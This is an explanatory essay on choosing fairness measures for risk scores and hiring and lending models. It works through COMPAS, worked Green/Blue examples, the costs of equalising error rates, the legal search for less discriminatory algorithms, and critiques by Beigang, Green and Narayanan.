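A developer who knows which uses of race the law allows still has to choose which fairness measure to aim for. A complaint that a score misleads judges about black defendants calls for a different measure from a complaint that too few black applicants get jobs. A general appeal to equality doesn't settle the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the principle of treating like cases alike can support either side of the COMPAS dispute. It supports equal error rates if people are alike when they turn out the same way, and scores that mean the same for everyone if people are alike when they pose the same risk.

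### From reasons to measures

Most of the reasons in the earlier sections lead to a particular measure, but only with the help of a further assumption.

| Reason for objecting to a disparity | Measure that follows | What one must assume |
|---|---|---|
| A score should be equally good evidence about everyone (Hedden) | Calibration within groups | The auditor has checked the groups that matter, and officials take scores at face value |
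| Mistakes should count equally, whoever suffers them (Long) | One risk threshold, applied to calibrated scores | A mistake does equal harm to members of each group |
| The same, when nobody can see the threshold (Hellman; Babic and Johnson King) | Error ratio parity, as evidence only | The groups have similar shares of clear and borderline cases |
| Qualified people should have equal chances (Hardt and colleagues) | Equal true positive rates, with "qualified" as the positive result | Records show who was really qualified |
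| Disadvantage should not follow race or sex (Eidelson) | Statistical parity, or at least a smaller gap in selection rates | Selection benefits the people selected and does not backfire on their group |
| Nobody should extend an earlier injustice (Hellman) | No comparison of rates; limits on how certain facts may count | The decision-maker can tell which facts injustice produced |

The true positive rate is the share of people with the trait whom the tool correctly identifies, or 100% minus the false negative rate. When the positive prediction is "high risk", the measure becomes equal false positive rates.

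Two people who share a reason can still disagree about policy if they make different assumptions. For example, people who share Long's concern will favour different thresholds if they disagree about whether jail does more harm to black defendants. Better evidence about what happens to people after jail could settle that disagreement, but confusion tables do not contain that evidence.

Equal chances for the qualified is the hardest of these aims to check, because nobody learns how rejected applicants would have turned out. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) write in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a lender may wait years to learn the outcome even for the people it accepts. The convenience of selection rates is a poor reason to prefer statistical parity, though it helps explain why lenders and courts use them so much.

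### One score, three uses

In the earlier example, one court judged 100 Greens and 100 Blues by a single threshold, and the two groups had very different error ratios. Suppose a calibrated score now gives each person's risk of rearrest. Among the Greens, 40 have a risk of 80%, 30 a risk of 60%, 20 a risk of 40% and 10 a risk of 20%. Among the Blues, 10 have a risk of 80%, 20 a risk of 60%, 30 a risk of 40% and 40 a risk of 20%. Anyone whose risk is above 50% gets the label "high risk".

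| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Harmless people labelled high risk | 20 of 40 (50%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| People heading for rearrest labelled low risk | 10 of 60 (17%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| High-risk labels that are right | 50 of 70 (71%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |

If a court detains everyone with the high-risk label, false positives harm the harmless defendants who are jailed, and false negatives harm the victims of crimes committed by those released. The second row favours the Blues, and it matters most to someone who thinks harmless people should face equal risks of jail. Someone who cares only that people of equal risk are treated equally has no complaint, because the court uses one threshold and the scores are accurate.

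Now suppose a county uses the label to offer people housing and job training. A false positive costs the county some money and gives a harmless person help they may not have needed. As in Long's example of payments to people at high risk, the people who will be rearrested but get no offer are the ones with a grievance. The relevant measure is therefore the false negative rate, which favours the Greens.

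The county could also lower the cut-off to 30% for everyone, a remedy the court lacks. This would raise the number of places from 100 to 150 and reduce the share of people the county misses to 3% of Greens and 20% of Blues. If the court did the same, it would jail another 50 people, 30 of them harmless. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by paying for extra places than by improving its predictions.

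Risk may also be the wrong basis for offering help. In Narayanan's example, one student might drop out of college because of academic difficulties and another to pursue a start-up. Both are at risk, but tutoring would benefit the first far more. A county that wants to do the most good with its money would need to predict who would benefit from training, and the relevant error rates would be those of that prediction.

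In the third use, an employer buys the score and rejects everyone with the label. False positives again hurt harmless people, but here rejecting someone with a correct label can also be a mistake. Someone who will be arrested for driving without a licence may be a good warehouse worker. Suppose 80% of people at every level of risk could do the job well. The employer then hires 30% of capable Greens (24 of 80) and 70% of capable Blues (56 of 80), the same shares as it hires of all Greens and all Blues. When a score is unrelated to the job, equal opportunity for the qualified and statistical parity are equivalent. The ratio of the two hiring rates, 43%, is well below four-fifths, and the employer would struggle to show that the score is job related.

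### Answering high risk with support

The contrast between jail and job training is central to Mayson's proposal for criminal justice in *Bias In, Bias Out*. She thinks officials should normally respond to high risk with support instead of restraint, because in the aggregate the risk of arrest is largely a product of disadvantage, and restraint adds to that disadvantage. A higher false positive rate among black defendants would then mean that more of them received help, which she calls an asset.

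Mayson's main example is a federal court programme in Philadelphia for people returning from prison with a medium or high risk of committing violent crime. The judges ask participants what they need. Lawyers, students and volunteers then help them find homes and jobs, clear old arrests from their records and recover suspended driving licences. Over eleven years, 15% of all participants were rearrested or had their release revoked, compared with 35.8% of similar people outside the programme. Some of that gap may arise because people determined to stay out of trouble have more reason to accept help. Mayson, who volunteered there, also concedes that there is little evidence about which measures reduce serious crime by individuals.

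Mayson anticipates the objection that the idea is naive. She replies that courts could still detain the few people who pose an acute threat, and could still punish people for crimes they have committed, since a prediction of risk is not a judgement of blame. But detaining people who pose an acute threat brings back the original problem, because a court has to decide who they are and will detain harmless people whom it wrongly puts in that category. Support can also be neglected in practice. Mayson reports that this tends to happen under focused deterrence, a policing strategy in which officers are supposed to offer social services to people at high risk of violence as well as threaten them with punishment.

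Mayson separates the measurement of risk from the response to it. In her view, a tool that only reports risk should give the same score to people with the same risk, make each score mean the same for each race, and rank people equally well within each race. The last requirement is questionable. In Hedden's coin example, the predictor ranks a randomly chosen person who gets heads above one who gets tails 80% of the time in room A and 60% of the time in room B (counting ties as half), though nobody could do better in room B. Mayson asks for equally good ranking only as a sign of equal usefulness, and she thinks tools for allocating loans, housing or education may need quite different measures.

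### What equalising costs

The drawbacks of equalising are clearest in detention decisions. The best-known estimates come from the 2017 paper *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, which used ProPublica's data on 3,377 Broward County defendants. The researchers built their own model to predict the risk of arrest for a violent crime within two years. It left out race and ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did. They then simulated detaining 30% of defendants under several rules. To satisfy each fairness measure with the least additional crime, they set different risk thresholds by race.

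| Rule | Share of detainees who are low risk | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

If a court detained 300 of 1,000 defendants using a single risk threshold for everyone, it would detain the 300 riskiest. Under statistical parity, 51 of the 300 detained would be low-risk, meaning that the single threshold would have released them, and 51 riskier defendants would go free instead. Released defendants would then commit about 109 violent crimes for every 100 they would commit under the single threshold.

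The single threshold also has a drawback, since it would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people with no later arrest for violence, it would detain 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones.

The figures in the table depend partly on how the researchers set up the problem. They fixed the number of detainees, so releasing a black defendant meant jailing someone else, usually at lower risk. A county could instead raise the threshold for black defendants and leave the extra cells empty, which would allow more crime but put no more low-risk people in jail. The researchers also assumed that every violent crime is equally bad and that detention does the same harm whoever is detained, which Long and Huq both dispute. The thresholds that produced these figures differ by race, so courts would probably strike them down.

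More recent research has questioned whether the conflict with accuracy is as general as the 2017 figures suggest. Laufer and colleagues calculated how accurate a decision rule can be before requiring equal selection rates makes it less accurate. They measure usefulness as the true positive rate minus λ times the false positive rate, where λ is the weight on false positives. With λ = 1, a perfect predictor scores 1. On ProPublica's counts, it would flag 51% of black defendants and 39% of white ones. Flagging another 296 white defendants who were not rearrested would close that gap with the smallest loss of usefulness. That adds 296/3,283, or 0.09, to the false positive rate, so a rule with equal selection rates could score as high as 0.91. COMPAS scores 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30.

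In principle, then, some rule would flag equal shares of each race and be just as useful as COMPAS. Finding it is harder, because the calculation assumes that someone already knows who will reoffend. Laufer and colleagues warn that reasonable models may be unable to reach many of the points their mathematics allows. Their result refutes the argument that unequal base rates always make a disparity unavoidable, but it does not overturn the 2017 estimates, which show what a court gives up by equalising when it has one set of risk estimates and can change only the thresholds.

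### Searching for a less discriminatory model

An employer or lender can change the model as well as the threshold, and the legal duty to adopt a less discriminatory alternative gives it a reason to do so. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each are qualified.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 45 qualified, 15 unqualified | 40 qualified, 10 unqualified |
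| Women selected | 35 qualified, 5 unqualified | 40 qualified, 10 unqualified |
| Total mistakes | 40 | 40 |
| Women's selection rate as a share of men's | 67% | 100% |

Each model selects 100 people, 80 of them qualified, so the employer has no business reason to prefer Model 1. Computer scientists call the existence of many equally accurate models *model multiplicity*. Different kinds of model can reach the same accuracy, as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains. The same kind of model can also come out differently each time a developer trains it, because training usually involves chance, for instance in the choice of training records. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that unless a model is already as accurate as the data allow, a developer who makes some effort can almost certainly find another that is equally accurate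 and less discriminatory.

Some searches achieve much more than others. Laufer and colleagues trained thousands of models on two public data sets and simulated a firm that trains 100 and picks the one with the smallest gap in selection rates. They then tested that model on fresh data and compared it with the average model. On the Adult data set, which is used to predict who earns over $50,000 a year, the gap fell by 4.5 percentage points for one type of model, with no statistically significant loss of usefulness. For another type, it fell by only 0.6 to 1 point, but the models became slightly more useful. For a third, it fell by 1.7 points, with a significant loss of usefulness. On a much smaller German credit data set, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no significant improvement.

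Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. They also proved that a firm with full information about its applicants can efficiently get as close to the best answer as it likes. If a claimant found a model with a much smaller disparity, a firm could hardly defend itself by saying that the best model is hard to compute.

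Firms need some protection against hindsight. A claimant who already knows who applied could construct a rule that fits those people perfectly but would be useless for anyone else. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask whether the alternative could reasonably be expected to perform as well on new applicants. They also oppose penalising a firm for rejecting a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. In their simulations on the Adult data, the model that looked best during development turned out to be the best of the 100 between 30% and 73% of the time. On the German data, it was the best less than 2% of the time.

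Critics of the duty complain that nobody has said when a search can end. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a stopping rule. The firm decides what it costs to train another model and what a reduction in the disparity is worth. If a model costs $500 and each percentage point is worth $25,000, the firm should continue until it expects the next model to reduce the disparity by less than 500/25,000, or 0.02 points. The firm cannot know that reduction in advance, so the paper shows how to calculate an upper limit on it, which holds with high probability, from the models trained so far. The firm could show the calculation to a court. On public credit and housing data, the gain from each additional model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was extremely small after fewer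 than 10.

This makes it hard for a firm to refuse a modest search because of its cost. But the firm decides how much a smaller disparity is worth, so a firm that sets this value near zero can stop searching almost immediately and still follow the rule. Courts would have to set a minimum value, and official guidance has been inconsistent. In 2020 the housing department stressed that firms need not accept "materially greater costs" for an alternative, but in 2023 it wrote that some additional cost would not rule out an alternative. The guarantee also covers only the kind of retraining the firm chose. For example, retraining with the same inputs would not have led Evolv to drop commuting distance.

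Rejected applicants are in a much weaker position than firms to find an alternative. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that the straightforward ways to find one require the trained model or much of its training data. Methods that need neither tend to assume that the model has a few simple inputs, which is not true of many current systems. The paper considers how a claimant with little data could show that a better trade-off between accuracy and disparity exists.

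Lenders have the most practice at this. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how American lenders test their models. Every regulated lender they heard about had a fair lending team. Some lenders sort possible inputs into green, yellow and red lists, with red for those they forbid. Lenders generally test only their riskiest models for disparate impact, such as those that approve loans or set prices, and their methods of searching for alternatives vary widely. Black and colleagues recruited interviewees partly through their own contacts, so the study may have missed less diligent lenders.

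They found that lenders did this work mainly because financial regulators inspect them. Examiners can inspect a lender even when nobody has complained, whereas the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit regulation, so lenders may now search less.

The duty to consider alternatives combines two of the reasons in the first table. It requires a practice to serve its purpose and, within that limit, favours smaller gaps in selection rates. Someone with a different objection could search for alternatives that reduce a different gap. For example, a county dissatisfied with COMPAS could train many models and choose, from among the most accurate, the one with the smallest gap in false positive rates. No statute requires this, and equalising every measure would still be algebraically impossible, but the county could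 reduce the gap before deciding how much accuracy to give up.

### Beigang's two ways of avoiding the choice

The philosopher Fabian Beigang thinks much of the conflict comes from using one measure to judge the fairness of both predictions and allocations. A prediction, which should be accurate, can be unfair by being systematically wrong about a group, while an allocation can be unfair by distributing jobs or jail time unjustly. On this view, Northpointe could be right about the score and ProPublica could be right about how courts use it.

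The distinction helps a county that has only considered changing the score, because it could instead change who goes to jail. But mostly the same conflict arises again when the county decides whom to jail. In the example of the 100 Greens and 100 Blues, if the county insists that harmless people in each group have the same risk of detention, it must treat some Greens and Blues with identical scores differently, so it still needs a reason to prefer one kind of equality over another.

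According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beigang also proposes comparing only matched pairs. An auditor would pair each Green with a Blue who is similar in every respect except group, then check both predictive parity and error rates. Suppose Greens and Blues with the same risk are similar enough to pair. The auditor can then match 10 pairs at 80% risk, 20 at 60%, 20 at 40% and 10 at 20%.

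| | 60 matched Greens | 60 matched Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30/60 = 50% | 30/60 = 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 20/30 = 67% | 20/30 = 67% |
| False positive rate | 10/30 = 33% | 10/30 = 33% |
| False negative rate | 10/30 = 33% | 10/30 = 33% |

Matching makes the base rates equal, so the measures no longer conflict. A tool that added points for being Green would fail the test, so the test is a good way to detect disparate treatment. However, it leaves out 40 people from each group. All 40 unmatched Greens have the high-risk label, and none of the unmatched Blues do. Anyone worried about disparate impact wants to know why so many Greens have no counterpart among the Blues, but the matched figures exclude those Greens.

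### What the comparison holds fixed

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument about sex and mathematics degrees is also an objection to matching people across races. If lower pay and heavier policing are part of what it is to be black in America, matching people by income or arrests removes part of what the auditor wants to study.

The encyclopedia distinguishes a strong and a modest version of this criticism. In the strong version, parity between people with different race labels in a data set has no bearing on fairness between real racial groups. In the modest version, anyone who reports such parity must defend the idea of race it relies on.

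An auditor can meet the modest demand by explaining what the comparison holds fixed and why. It makes sense to compare people with the same arrest record when checking whether a clerk adds points to black defendants' scores, but not when checking whether a tool deepens an existing pattern of disadvantage, because differences in arrests are part of that pattern.

The strong version of this criticism goes too far. Counting how many black and white people a court jails requires only a rough record of whom society treats as black or white, not an assumption that race is separable from income or policing. The harm to families and neighbourhoods is real however philosophers define race. The criticism is stronger against matched comparisons, and against claims about what would have happened if a defendant had been white, than against statistical parity.

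### Looking beyond the decision

A university that admits students strictly by their grades treats equally qualified applicants alike, but if black students went to worse schools, it also passes on that inequality. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, uses this example to argue that the whole debate about measures rests on the mistake of examining decisions in isolation. He says researchers who do this find that no procedure can satisfy every measure, and conclude that fairness is impossible. He wants reformers to reduce the social inequalities that feed into a decision and the harm it does to people who are decided against.

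The formulas from the COMPAS dispute show how each strategy would help. Equal base rates are one of the two exceptions to the impossibility theorem, so a policy that brought rates of rearrest closer together would weaken the conflict between the measures. Reducing the harm would leave the error rates as unequal as before, but the inequality would have less effect on the time defendants serve. In the earlier example based on Chouldechova's model, the heavy penalty was 12 months longer than the light one, and black defendants who were not rearrested served about 2.6 months more than their white counterparts. If the heavy penalty were only two months longer, the gap in time served would be 0.4 months.

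"Escape" is still too strong a word for this, because schools and neighbourhoods take decades to change and judges have to decide cases in the meantime. Smaller penalties also don't solve the problem when the good is scarce, since a university with 1,000 places has to turn people away however it treats them. Green adds that discrimination law would generally bar giving up equal predictive value for the sake of justice. That is probably true of separate cut-offs by race, but as Hellman argues, a developer can give up equal predictive value without classifying anyone by race.

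Narayanan's more radical criticism is that fairness belongs to a whole system of decisions, including the officials who use a score and the people who can appeal against it, and that looking for it in the algorithm alone is a category error. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than black ones. Research he quotes by Megan Stevenson found that this came from differences between judges rather than from the scores, so no test of the scores would have revealed it. Judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail practices more than judges in racially mixed cities did, while black and white defendants in the same county saw similar increases in release.

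His other main example is hiring software. Vendors advertise that their products have passed audits for bias, but as far as he knows none has let independent researchers check whether the products predict job performance. Journalists found that one video-interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A useless tool can easily pass a bias audit. Software that rejected 30% of applicants at random would satisfy statistical parity and have equal error rates across groups, apart from chance. Disparate-impact law can also miss such a tool, because an employer has to prove that a test relates to the job only after someone has shown a disparity.

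These examples show that passing a fairness measure is not enough, but they do not show that the measures are useless. If a parole board added ten points to every Green's score, the scores would be defective even if some judges ignored them. Narayanan regards equal error rates as a meaningful measure and thinks all such measures can serve as diagnostics that may alert people to a discriminatory system, but never as constraints a system must satisfy. Hellman takes much the same view of error ratios. The Kentucky finding also depended on comparing release rates by race. Stevenson applied the comparison to judges' decisions as well as to the scores.

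Narayanan also doubts that scholars should be the ones to choose. In 2016 an investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as black residents to live in neighbourhoods where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. He thinks that the policy was unjust because it perpetuated old inequalities, but that the public has to decide how far a company must go to correct them. If so, the public still needs to know what each answer would require. A legislature that wants equal access has to specify whether the same share of each race must have access, or whether neighbourhoods that cost the same to serve must be treated equally, and philosophers can help it see the difference.

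Whether a risk score can justify detention at all may matter more than which fairness measure the score satisfies. Stevenson and Mayson asked people in a survey to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. Narayanan reports that they concluded that even short periods in jail do such grave harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify them, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose that risk. A court that accepted this would stop detaining people based on risk scores, so its false positive rate would be zero for both black and white defendants.
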